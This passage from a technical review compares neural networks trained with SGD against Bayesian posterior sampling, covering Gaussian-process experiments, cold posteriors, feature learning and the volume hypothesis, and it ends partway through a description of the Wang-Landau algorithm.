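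### Convolutional networks and LSTMs

Results varied more in the squared-error experiments on other networks and data. The last two columns of the table show how much of each distribution's probability lay on functions found in both samples.

| Network and data | Error, trained | Error, Gaussian process | Shared, trained | Shared, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
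| Convolutional with max pooling, Fashion-MNIST | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, radar signals | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The match looks best on Fashion-MNIST, but it concerns a single function. Over 99 per cent of the trained networks and of the Gaussian process draws gave the same labelling, evidently one with two mistakes. Agreement on one labelling out of 10^30 possible ones is remarkable, but it leaves almost no range of probabilities to compare.

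Runs with cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser produced more variety, and the trained networks' probabilities were again strongly correlated with those of the posterior. The average error was 2.25 per cent without max pooling and 1.96 per cent with it. Adding max pooling raised the probability of the most common one-error labelling both in the trained networks and in the posterior. This shared change is better evidence than a match in one fixed network.

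The LSTM learned from 45,000 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a test set of only 50. The figures in the table come from 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 Gaussian process draws. With so few samples, two sets drawn from the same distribution would also differ in their rarer functions, so the modest overlap is hard to interpret. A larger run, with 10,000 networks and cross-entropy loss, had an average error of 4.28 per cent and showed a reasonable correlation. But expectation propagation gave such low probabilities that the group multiplied all of them by 115,000 to make them add up to 1. For MNIST the corresponding factor was 3.59. A common factor does not affect the correlation, but the larger run therefore provides no evidence about absolute probabilities. The case for LSTMs is much weaker than the case for fully connected networks.

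### Where the agreement weakens

When the training set was 1,000 MNIST digits instead of 10,000, the functions that the Gaussian process found accounted for about 40 per cent of the probability of those found by Adagrad, another variant of SGD. The overlap was much greater with 5,000 digits or more.

Random labels had a larger effect. The group randomised 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels and used a test set of 50 images:

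| Training labels | Error, SGD | Error, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| all correct | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| 20% randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |

With the randomised labels, the functions that both methods found held 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of SGD's. About three-quarters of SGD's runs therefore ended at functions that posterior sampling did not find. Small samples cannot explain this, because the posterior was still concentrated on functions that both methods found, and the errors differed by more than a factor of two. Posterior sampling generalised clearly better than SGD on this task.

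### Why large regions should attract training

Mingard and colleagues offer one argument to explain both the agreement and its failure. Each function that fits the training data occupies a region of weight space, and the size of that region, weighted by the distribution of random weights, is proportional to P_B(f|S). Each function also has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it, and the size of that basin is P_SGD(f|S). If the regions differ in size by dozens of orders of magnitude, the details of training would have to distort them by similarly large factors to change which functions training is most likely to find.

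A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose training multiplies each function's probability by a random factor, so that

log₁₀ P_SGD = log₁₀ P_B + e

where e is independent of the function and has a standard deviation of s. If log₁₀ P_B has a standard deviation of b across functions, the correlation between the two logarithms is b/√(b² + s²). A typical distortion of one order of magnitude means s = 1. The correlation is then 0.995 when b = 10, but 0.71 when b = 1 and 0.29 when b = 0.3. The same amount of distortion is invisible under a strong bias and overwhelming under a weak one.

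Randomising labels does weaken the bias. In the group's calculations, as more of the training labels were corrupted, the average log-probability of a labelling fell less steeply with its number of errors. The number of labellings with many errors then matters more. On 50 test images, the Gaussian process average is close to three errors and SGD's is close to seven. There are 19,600 possible labellings with three errors and about 100 million with seven, or about 5,000 times as many. When the posterior favours each three-error labelling over each seven-error one by only a little more than that factor, a moderate effect from the optimiser is enough to make most runs end with about seven errors.

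The size of the basins explains the loss of correlation but not SGD's extra errors. Random distortions would weaken the correlation, but over so many functions they would largely cancel out and leave the average error about where it was. For the error to rise from 5.80 to 13.4 per cent, training must systematically favour functions with higher error.

The argument has a precedent in biology. Folded RNA shapes occur in nature about as often as they do among random sequences, even though evolution, a complicated search process, produced the natural molecules. Researchers call this the "arrival of the frequent", because a search tends to find common outcomes first and may stop before it reaches a rare one.

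An older argument starts from the noise in SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if this noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, SGD would behave like a particle in thermal motion. At the right temperature, the time it spent in each region would match the Bayesian posterior. Real SGD noise, however, is stronger in some directions than in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which reaches an equilibrium where it fluctuates around one optimum. This analysis does not address which of many solutions training reaches. Most of the networks in the 2020 comparison also stopped training as soon as they reached zero training error, long before any such equilibrium. The basin argument does not need an equilibrium, but it is a heuristic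 that nobody has proved for these networks.

### What the choice of optimiser still changes

The posterior does not depend on how anyone trains the network, so it cannot account for differences between optimisers. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, those differences were not small:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
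| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

The highest error is 2.6 times the lowest. Larger batches raised the error with cross-entropy loss but lowered it with squared error, so these differences do not support a general rule about good training. Longer training brought Adam somewhat closer to the posterior. After 64 more passes through the data, its error at batch size 128 fell from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and its probabilities scattered less around the Bayesian prediction.

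Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent on their MNIST task, and every optimiser had an error below 3 per cent. They attribute the drop from 50 to about 2 per cent to the prior, and the rest to the optimiser. That division is convincing for MNIST, where the prior leaves so little error, but less obviously right for a task on which the prior alone does badly.

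### How far the method can go

The test sets are tiny because larger ones make repeated functions too rare to count. If errors on different images are independent, a labelling with probability p on 100 images corresponds to one with probability of about p² on 200. Doubling the test set therefore roughly squares the number of samples required, since a function that appears once in a thousand runs on the smaller set appears about once in a million on the larger one. A labelling with p = 0.1 on 100 images would correspond to one with probability of about 10^−100 on the full MNIST test set of 10,000. The group could extend their results to larger sets only by assuming independence and multiplying the probabilities.

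For the same reason, they measured P_SGD only for functions with a probability above roughly one in a million. They conjecture that P_SGD, like the posterior, keeps falling as error increases, but nobody can observe that by counting.

All the tasks had two labels, and none used CIFAR-10, where changes in the hidden layers may matter more. The group chose wide layers so that the Gaussian process would be a good approximation. Because training changes hidden layers less as they become wider, this choice makes the comparison cleaner but also selects the networks most likely to match random sampling.

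### Replacing the Gaussian process with real networks

Random sampling can estimate the posterior of a seven-input network without a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues drew ten billion random settings of the network's weights and kept those that fitted 32 of the 128 possible inputs, a procedure known as guess and check. For every target function they tried, the resulting probabilities were correlated with SGD's and similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely function with about twice its posterior probability. Expectation propagation was much less reliable and greatly underestimated the probabilities for the more complex targets. The targets all had to be functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few of the sampled networks would have fitted the examples.

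Larger networks need a more efficient way of sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through weight space in small random steps, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of this method to a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Apart from some refinements to the step sizes, the sampler is SGD with momentum and added random noise.

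The average prediction of the sampled networks was right on 88.2 per cent of the test images, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.22 per cent. Sampling also did worse than SGD on film reviews, where a network with convolutional and LSTM layers reached 81.95 per cent. The results improved when the group sampled from a sharpened posterior,

p_T(w|S) ∝ [p(S|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. Here w is the weights, p(w) their prior density and p(S|w) the probability that the network assigns to the training labels. T = 1 is the true posterior, and lower values concentrate the samples on weights that score best. Researchers call the improvement the cold posterior effect. On its face, it counts against the idea that SGD is a Bayesian sampler.

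SGD's advantage did not seem to come from its starting weights. When Wenzel and colleagues interrupted SGD, ran the sampler for 500 passes through the data and then switched back, SGD regained its usual accuracy. They suspected the prior instead, because their random residual networks put nearly all images into the same few classes. This is the familiar bias toward constant functions, but here it would be a defect. The best temperature also fell as they added layers or units to fully connected networks. If the posterior itself were responsible, that would weaken the Bayesian account for larger networks.

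Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different result using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler that needs far more computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, follows its path across the posterior surface, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The group collected 720 samples of a similar residual network on 512 specialised processors, using as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

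| Study and test images | Average of posterior samples | One trained network | Average of 50 trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 92.22% | – |
| Izmailov and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.64% | 83.44% | 88.49% |
| Izmailov and colleagues, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 70.91% | 71.04% | 76.99% |

The trained networks differ by almost nine points on CIFAR-10 largely because Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images) and Izmailov and colleagues did not. Augmentation also appears to be the main source of the cold posterior effect. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.46 to 91.12 per cent with augmentation, but reduced it from 86.93 to 85.20 per cent without it. One likely reason is that augmentation gives the network more training data than the formula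 for the posterior accounts for.

Data augmentation is probably not the only cause. Wenzel and colleagues still found a small gain at low temperature in a run without augmentation, from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each of the three factors in its title on its own, where curation means removing examples with doubtful labels. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) still described the conditions for the effect as hard to determine. The four-point gap in the first study is therefore weak evidence that SGD departs from the posterior, since the sampler and SGD treated augmented data differently.

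The 2021 results do not simply show the reverse, because an average over 720 networks has an advantage over any one of them, and P_SGD and P_B are probabilities of single functions. It is fairer to compare the average of the posterior samples with that of 50 trained networks. The two averages differ by only 1.15 points in accuracy and choose the same class for 91.52 per cent of the test images. One chain of the sampler agreed with the other two on 94.01 per cent, so the trained networks came fairly close to the highest agreement one could expect. This is the best evidence in either study that SGD and posterior sampling give similar results on a deeper network with ten classes, although two averages can agree even if the individual networks behind them differ.

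The match was also worse when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar damage. Agreement between the two averages fell to 79.29 per cent, and the trained networks were six percentage points more accurate than the sampled ones. Two sets of networks can therefore label ordinary photographs almost identically and still differ on other images.

Izmailov and colleagues also report that individual samples from their posterior performed worse than networks trained with SGD. In the 2020 comparison, single draws from the Gaussian process did about as well as single trained networks, but the two studies define the posterior differently. P_B(f|S) excludes any network that gets a training example wrong, whereas Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from a posterior that only gives such a network less weight.

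That difference has a large effect when there are many weights. With 40,960 training images, raising the average loss by 0.01 multiplies p(S|w) by e^−410. A residual network of this size has about 270,000 weights, so a region 0.15 per cent wider along each of them has e^410 times the volume, which cancels the penalty. The sampler therefore mostly draws networks with a higher training loss than SGD reaches. In a small fully connected network on MNIST, networks sampled at T = 1 did much worse than trained networks on noisy test images. At T = 0.001, which forces a closer fit to the training data, the gap disappeared.

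Single samples may thus perform poorly because they fit the training data less closely, rather than because SGD and random sampling differ among networks that fit it. Neither study restricted its samples to networks that classify every training example correctly, so neither measured P_B(f|S) for a residual network.

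## Networks that change their internal features during training

Most comparisons between training and random sampling rely on the Gaussian process limit, which leaves out the changes that training makes to a practical network's hidden layers. If networks generalise because of those changes, measurements on untrained networks explain much less than they seem to.

Mingard describes a network as a set of features followed by a weighted sum:

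g(x) = Σ_k θ_k Φ_k(x; w)

Each Φ_k is the output of one unit in the last hidden layer, w is all the weights up to that layer, and the θ_k are the weights of the final layer. Feature learning is any change in the Φ_k during training. Without it, training adjusts only the θ_k, so the network can only combine the features produced by its random initial weights. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) cites transfer learning as perhaps the most convincing evidence that real networks learn features. In transfer learning, engineers put new layers on top of the early layers of a trained network and train the new layers on a related task. This works well, so the early layers must have learned something useful from the first task.

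### Why very wide networks can keep their starting features

A linear network with one hidden layer shows where the freezing comes from. Its output is VUx, where x is a single number, U is a column of n weights and V is a row of n weights. Standard initialisation makes the weights in U about 1 in size and those in V about 1/√n, which keeps the output from growing with n. The learning rate has to shrink as 1/n, because otherwise a single step would change the output more and more as the network got wider. The gradient for each weight in U is proportional to the matching weight in V, so one step changes it by about

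1/n × 1/√n = n^(−3/2)

At a width of 100, this change is a thousandth of the weight's size, and at 10,000 it is a millionth. The weights in V also change little, by about 1/n each, but the combined effect of all n changes on the output does not shrink with width. In the limit of infinite width, only the last layer learns. *Lecture notes* (2026) explains that the hidden representations then do not depend on the training target. A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels would have the same hidden layers.

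The freezing comes from this choice of scales, not from width alone, so a larger network is not automatically closer to the Gaussian process. If the weights in V start at about 1/n and the learning rate for U grows in proportion to n, one step changes each weight in U by about n × 1/n = 1, as much as the weight itself, at any width. Under this scheme, called the maximal update parameterisation, a learning rate tuned on a small model also works on a large one. Scale also matters in finite networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling down a network's output promotes feature learning, and scaling it up keeps the features closer to their starting values.

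### A disagreement on CIFAR-10

After the close match on MNIST, Mingard repeated the comparison on two-class CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. The trained networks averaged 85.3 per cent accuracy and the Gaussian process 83.9 per cent. (The thesis labels both figures as errors, but error rates that high would be far worse than guessing between two classes, and its text describes the two methods as similar in accuracy.) But the two methods' probabilities for individual functions were much less correlated than on MNIST.

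The difference is clearer on individual images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75 per cent of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5 per cent of the time. If the two distributions were the same, their error rates would match on every image. The overall scores are close only because each method does well on some images that the other gets wrong.

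In the earlier experiments, training often exaggerated the posterior's biases, roughly as if P_SGD were proportional to P_B raised to a power *a* slightly above 1. This exaggeration cannot explain why the trained networks' error rate on these two images is far lower than the posterior's. If errors on different images are independent, it raises the odds on each image to the power *a*. At *a* = 2, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong label would become 9 to 1, and the error rate would rise from 75 to 90 per cent.

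Mingard attributes the disagreement to feature learning and concludes that the prior is not sufficient to understand generalisation. He found that training barely changed the last hidden layer's features in the fully connected MNIST network but changed them significantly in the CIFAR-10 network. This fits his explanation, but the evidence comes from one small network. He also compared that network with an infinitely wide version of itself, so the Gaussian process approximation may account for part of the disagreement, and random samples of the finite network might have matched training better.

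### A large gap without new features

The difference in error between trained networks and posterior samples is much bigger in the chaotic regime, for another reason. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. At σ_w = 1, trained networks and posterior samples made nearly the same number of errors. At σ_w = 5, the trained networks got 9.81 per cent of the test images wrong and the posterior samples 41.0 per cent. When he took a majority vote over many posterior samples, the error dropped to about 10 per cent. The majority vote of the trained networks gave the same label as the posterior vote on all but one test image.

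For each test image, the Gaussian process posterior gives an output with mean μ and standard deviation s. If μ has the correct sign, one sample is wrong with probability Φ(−|μ|/s), which is 41 per cent when |μ|/s = 0.23. The average of 100 samples has a standard deviation of s/10, so it is wrong with probability Φ(−2.3), about 1 per cent. Large initial weights raise s relative to μ, which makes single samples unreliable even where the average is right.

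Training seems to find the average directly. According to Mingard, gradient steps act fastest in the directions where the features vary most, and the output grows along those directions until the random part left over from the initial weights hardly matters. The network doesn't need to learn new features for this to happen.

The original claim that P_SGD is close to P_B fails badly here, since their errors differ by 31 percentage points. The weaker claim that the posterior determines the label training usually gives each image still holds. The prior also remains a useful guide to the effect of σ_w, because the trained networks did much worse at σ_w = 5 than at σ_w = 1. But the weaker claim does not extend to the disagreement on CIFAR-10, where the posterior chose the wrong label for two images 75 per cent of the time. Its majority vote was therefore also wrong, and a network that found the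 posterior's average would have made the same mistakes.

### What trained features add

To see how much a network can do without feature learning, Mingard and his colleagues froze the hidden layers of a five-layer convolutional network at their random starting values and trained only the last layer on MNIST. The network needed about 1,000 units in its last hidden layer to fit the training set, and it then labelled about 95 per cent of the test images correctly. When they trained every layer, 20 units were enough, and accuracy was close to 100 per cent on both the training and test sets. A frozen network needs many units because only a few random features are useful. Even with 1,000 units, the trained features gave better results.

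This is strong evidence against using the Gaussian process to describe narrow networks, but weaker evidence against P_B(f|S) itself, because 20-unit networks with all their weights drawn at random would also have very unusual hidden layers if we kept only those that fitted MNIST.

Many practical classifiers are narrow in this sense. An 18-layer residual network has 512 units in its last hidden layer, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In Mingard's experiments, the error of the Gaussian process for this architecture fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew. The trained network's error fell at a similar rate at first, then faster. Its features changed at about the same point, somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, after which the network relied on about ten features, one per class. Mingard leaves open whether the change in features caused the faster improvement. Either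 way, close agreement between the network and the Gaussian process on a few thousand images is a poor guide to how they compare on the full dataset.

The way someone trains a network also matters more on harder data. Each of the following comparisons uses a single architecture, an 18-layer residual network:

| Data | Training choice | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.005 | 66.3% |
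| CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.05 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.2 | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | no weight decay | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | weight decay 0.0001 | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | weight decay 0.001 | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | all layers trained together | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | layers trained one after another | 82% |

Random guessing would give 1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All the networks fitted nearly all their training examples. The posterior is the same for every learning rate, so the 12-point gap on CIFAR-100 must come from the optimiser. On MNIST, the Oxford group attributed only a point or two to the optimiser. These experiments do not show how well a posterior sample would do on CIFAR-100, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy there comes from the prior.

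### Feature learning within a Bayesian account

A network can change its features and still follow a Bayesian posterior. The clearest example is Mingard's discrete network, where every function corresponds to a logical formula and weight decay penalises long formulas. With weight decay of strength λ, the posterior becomes approximately

P_λ(f|S) ∝ e^(−λL(f)) P_B(f|S)

Here L(f) is the length of the shortest formula for f, which is 32 for four-bit parity and 448 for seven-bit parity. At λ = 0.01, weight decay multiplies the probability of four-bit parity by 0.73 and that of seven-bit parity by 0.011.

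Mingard trained networks with seven inputs using a random search that samples from this posterior. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on six or seven, however many examples they saw. Weight decay improved accuracy on parities of up to four bits. With it, the network trained on the four-bit parity learned the eight clauses of the shortest formula, which are the best possible features for that task. Weight decay made little difference on longer parities, because the prior probability was already tiny and even the shortest formula was long.

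Something similar can happen in networks with continuous weights, if they train with very small, noisy steps until they reach equilibrium. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the Bayesian posterior that the weights follow at that point. Noise of temperature T and weight decay of strength γ give the prior a variance of T/γ, so stronger decay means a narrower prior. In this model, the features stay close to their starting point when the noise is high and reorganise around the task once the noise falls below a critical level.

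Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, extended the Bayesian treatment to infinitely wide networks that learn features. They found that, under the maximal update scaling, such a network is still a kernel method, meaning that it predicts from similarities between inputs, but these similarities depend on the training labels. On standard datasets, these adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed kernels of earlier infinite-width limits.

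However, this adaptive posterior differs from P_B(f|S). Compared with the standard scaling, the new one divides a random network's output by an extra factor proportional to √n. This does not change the sign of any output, so the prior over two-class labellings stays the same. The posterior changes because the training targets are the numbers +1 and −1. Random outputs are about 1/√n in size, far too small to match those targets, so a network that matches them must have unusual features. The same prior over functions is therefore compatible with both frozen and learned features, depending on how closely the outputs must match the targets. If the only condition is that every training label is correct, the posterior is P_B(f|S) under both scalings.

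Matching any of these posteriors also requires tiny, noisy steps, and the learning rates that gave the best results on CIFAR-100 are far too high for that. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that real networks probably do not sample from the Bayesian posterior.

### More feature learning is not always better

The Oxford group has replied to the view that feature learning is what makes networks generalise. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how far the features move, from the quality of the resulting features. They measure quality by comparing the trained network with its neural tangent kernel, which describes the same network when its features stay fixed:

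Δ(m) = error of the kernel − error of the network

Both errors are for training sets of m examples. A large positive Δ means the network learned features much more useful than those it started with.

They then asked whether the usual measures of the strength of feature learning predict generalisation. They trained the same networks on true labels and on shuffled labels, which make generalisation impossible. A measure that tracks useful features should clearly separate the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel during training did not do so for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and neither did the number of features that a residual network used in its output. In a fully connected network trained on 20,000 examples of an artificial task, the last layer looked more organised with shuffled labels than with true ones, although the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with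 true ones. Only the first layer showed a clear pattern with true labels that was absent with shuffled ones.

These results are convincing evidence against the measures, but they do not show that feature learning is unimportant. A network also has to change its features to memorise shuffled labels, so a similar amount of change is unsurprising. When the group multiplied the network's output by 100, the measured difference between true and shuffled labels disappeared, but the network generalised about as well as before. If the larger output had frozen the features, the error should have risen to the kernel's much higher level. More likely, useful features still formed and the measure failed to detect them.

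The same paper contains some of the best evidence that feature learning matters. Its artificial tasks included staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds a variable to the one before. With more than about 1,000 training examples, fully connected networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than their tangent kernels, both on these functions and on functions that depend on only a few directions in the input.

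Fixed features work poorly on such tasks. With 30 inputs, there are 4,060 products of three different variables. A kernel that treats all the inputs alike gives these products equal weight before training, so it needs enough examples to distinguish among all of them. A network that can change its features may learn x₁ first, which narrows the search to products that include x₁.

Staircase functions are simple in the sense that a very short program can compute them. The networks learned them efficiently, but the fixed kernels did not. So a trained network can favour simple functions for reasons that its infinitely wide version, with fixed features, does not capture. This is a serious problem for the argument that measurements in the infinite-width limit explain generalisation, even though the trained networks do end up at simple functions. The comparison used the tangent kernel rather than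 samples from P_B(f|S), so it does not show what random finite networks that fit the same data would do.

Results on CIFAR-10 fit the fixed-feature account better. A wide residual network and its tangent kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 training examples. Göring and colleagues explain that the kernel of a convolutional network already favours smooth, local patterns, which suit photographs. The importance of feature learning therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture, and image classification with small training sets is one of the easier cases to explain by the prior.

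Other experiments support the group's point that stronger feature learning is not always better. In Mingard's layer-by-layer training, the early layers aligned more closely with the correct labels than in ordinary training, but accuracy fell from 94 to 82 per cent. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), residual networks learned parts of CIFAR-10 one after another, and those whose features changed more forgot more of the earlier parts.

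By contrast, a result on deep networks suggests that feature learning becomes more valuable as networks grow. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) tested three ways of scaling networks as they get deeper. Only the one that kept every layer learning features gave a consistently lower validation loss with added depth, though that scaling rule may also help for other reasons.

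### How close real networks come to a frozen limit

Even the wide networks that researchers choose for clean comparisons may learn some features, so recent results do not support a simple division between networks with frozen features and networks with learned ones. Infinite-width theory predicts that the hidden layers of such networks should hardly change. But *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer changed significantly in finite ReLU networks with far more weights than they needed.

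Noise in the training labels can also determine whether a network's features change. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), a wide residual network trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 behaved much like its linearised version, in which the features cannot change. The same network followed a very different path when the researchers added random noise to the labels during training. This may be relevant to the MNIST experiment with 20 per cent random labels, where SGD and posterior sampling also gave different results, although that experiment kept its wrong labels fixed instead of adding fresh noise.

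For transformers, the evidence is more theoretical. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified form of attention followed by a two-layer network. They calculated that the network would behave like its tangent kernel only at a width of more than 10^24 on MNIST and 10^29 on CIFAR-10. The required width is so large because this attention step cubes the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions of variation in the data, and the width grows with the square of the result. For MNIST the ratio is about 1,000, so this factor alone is about 1,000^6, or 10^18.

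In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network came closer to its kernel as it got wider, while the network with attention did not. This is a reason to doubt that large transformers behave like frozen kernels, but the experiments did not measure a large transformer. Their attention step also averages over the whole training set, whereas a language model's attention averages over positions in a single text. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how much kernel-like behaviour affects the way state-of-the-art models improve with scale.

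## Random search and counting solutions

Guess and check, the most direct way to sample P_B(f|S), draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. It works on finite networks without a Gaussian process, as in the seven-input experiment of Mingard and colleagues, but it becomes very slow on larger problems. A network that labelled two-class examples by coin flips would fit 16 of them about once in 65,536 draws, and 32 of them about once in 4.3 billion. The method is therefore too slow for training, but it is a good comparison for SGD because its only bias comes from the random weights.

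### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed that networks generalise because, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space. This is the volume hypothesis. If ε(f) is the error of a function f on new inputs, the average error of guess and check is

Σ_f P_B(f|S) ε(f)

and the hypothesis is that this average is low. In a weak version, "low" means far below the error of guessing. In a strong version, it means about as low as the error of SGD, so that nobody needs the optimiser's own preferences to explain generalisation. Most of the dispute is about the strong version.

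Simplicity bias concerns only the prior P(f), whereas the volume hypothesis also depends on the correct labels. With random labels, the architecture's bias stays the same but the volume hypothesis is false. The hypothesis combines two claims, that untrained networks favour simple functions and that simple functions suit the task. If guess and check does badly on some dataset, that result alone does not show which claim failed.

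Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. As a basic explanation, they argue, it is "either tautological or ill-defined", since whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set. That is a fair objection to stopping at volume as an explanation, but anyone can still test the hypothesis on a particular dataset. (Some researchers use the same name for a claim about local volume, the amount of weight space around one trained network.)

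### Two classes and sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues tested guess and check alongside pattern search, which tries changes to the weights without calculating gradients and keeps those that lower the loss. Both methods were practical only with small training sets, where they reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the tendency to find good solutions does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

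Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a problem with the way the earlier group had started SGD. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 MNIST images, and collected 2,000 networks from each method that fitted all 16. With the earlier group's initial weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the two methods had almost the same test accuracy. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD did far better:

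| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, Kaiming initialisation | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. Some training images may then lie barely on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. With smaller initial weights, the loss is larger at that point, so SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the examples. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU network does not change the labels it predicts.

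Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training set, yet further training on the same images improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the hypothesis, because if typical solutions were as good as SGD's, moving away from one should not help so reliably.

The weak version holds in this experiment. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and random networks that fit just 16 images reach 82.8 per cent, about 70 per cent of the way from guessing to well-tuned SGD. However, the random networks make more than four times as many errors as well-tuned SGD.

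### Why the two groups disagreed about width

Chiang and colleagues had also argued that widening a network increases the share of good solutions. As evidence, they compared networks with similar training losses. This comparison requires removing the effect of scale, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its data lowers its loss. They did this by dividing each output by the product of the overall sizes of the weight matrices.

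According to Peleg and Hein, that correction works for networks of one architecture but not for comparisons between widths, because the size of a matrix is only loosely related to what the network computes. They instead divided the output by an estimate of its steepest slope. This ratio estimates the minimum distance from an input to the boundary. For example, if the output is 2 and never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, the input must be at least 0.5 from the boundary. Guess and check improved with width when the earlier group's corrected loss was held fixed, but got worse when the new one was held fixed.

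A conclusion that reverses depending on the correction is weak evidence, and Peleg and Hein based their main claims on plain average test accuracy. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks trained with SGD generalised better in every setting. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed with width, apart from a slight rise at the narrow end for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The share of random networks that fitted the training set also hardly changed with width.

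Valle Pérez and colleagues would predict the constant share, since they argued that size should hardly affect the prior. But the constant share also means the prior does not explain why wider networks do better. In these experiments, that improvement came from SGD, which found solutions with larger distances to the boundary as the networks grew.

Depth had a different effect. Randomly drawn networks fitted the data less often as depth increased, and those that did fit generalised worse. Networks trained with SGD also generalised worse with depth, or about the same, so the researchers, Peleg and Hein, attribute this effect to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do well with enough data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that randomly drawn ones would too, but guess and check cannot handle training sets that large.

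They also found that even their narrowest network could generalise well when they trained it with SGD on 400 images. The resulting weights would also fit a small subset of those images, but training with SGD on the subset alone did not produce weights that generalised as well. Weights that generalise well can therefore exist and fit the data even when neither method is likely to find them.

### How to count solutions without finding them by chance

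A network guessing at random among ten classes would label 600 images correctly about once in 10^600 draws. Researchers have studied training sets of this size with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method published in 2001 for estimating how many states of a physical system have each energy.

In a neural network, the "states" are settings of the weights. We can group them into cells by training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and let g(A, Q) be the number of settings in each cell, or their volume if the weights are continuous. Guess and check would probably end in the cell with the largest g among those with perfect training accuracy.

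Suppose we already knew g. We could then set up a random walk that visited each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q). A cell with a billion settings would get no more visits in total than a cell with one, so the walk would spend as much time among the rare networks that fit everything as among the common ones that fit almost nothing. The algorithm learns g while it walks:

1. Set g to 1 in every cell, set a factor f to e (about 2.718), and start an empty tally of visits.
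2. Propose a small random change to the weights and work out the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, stay put.
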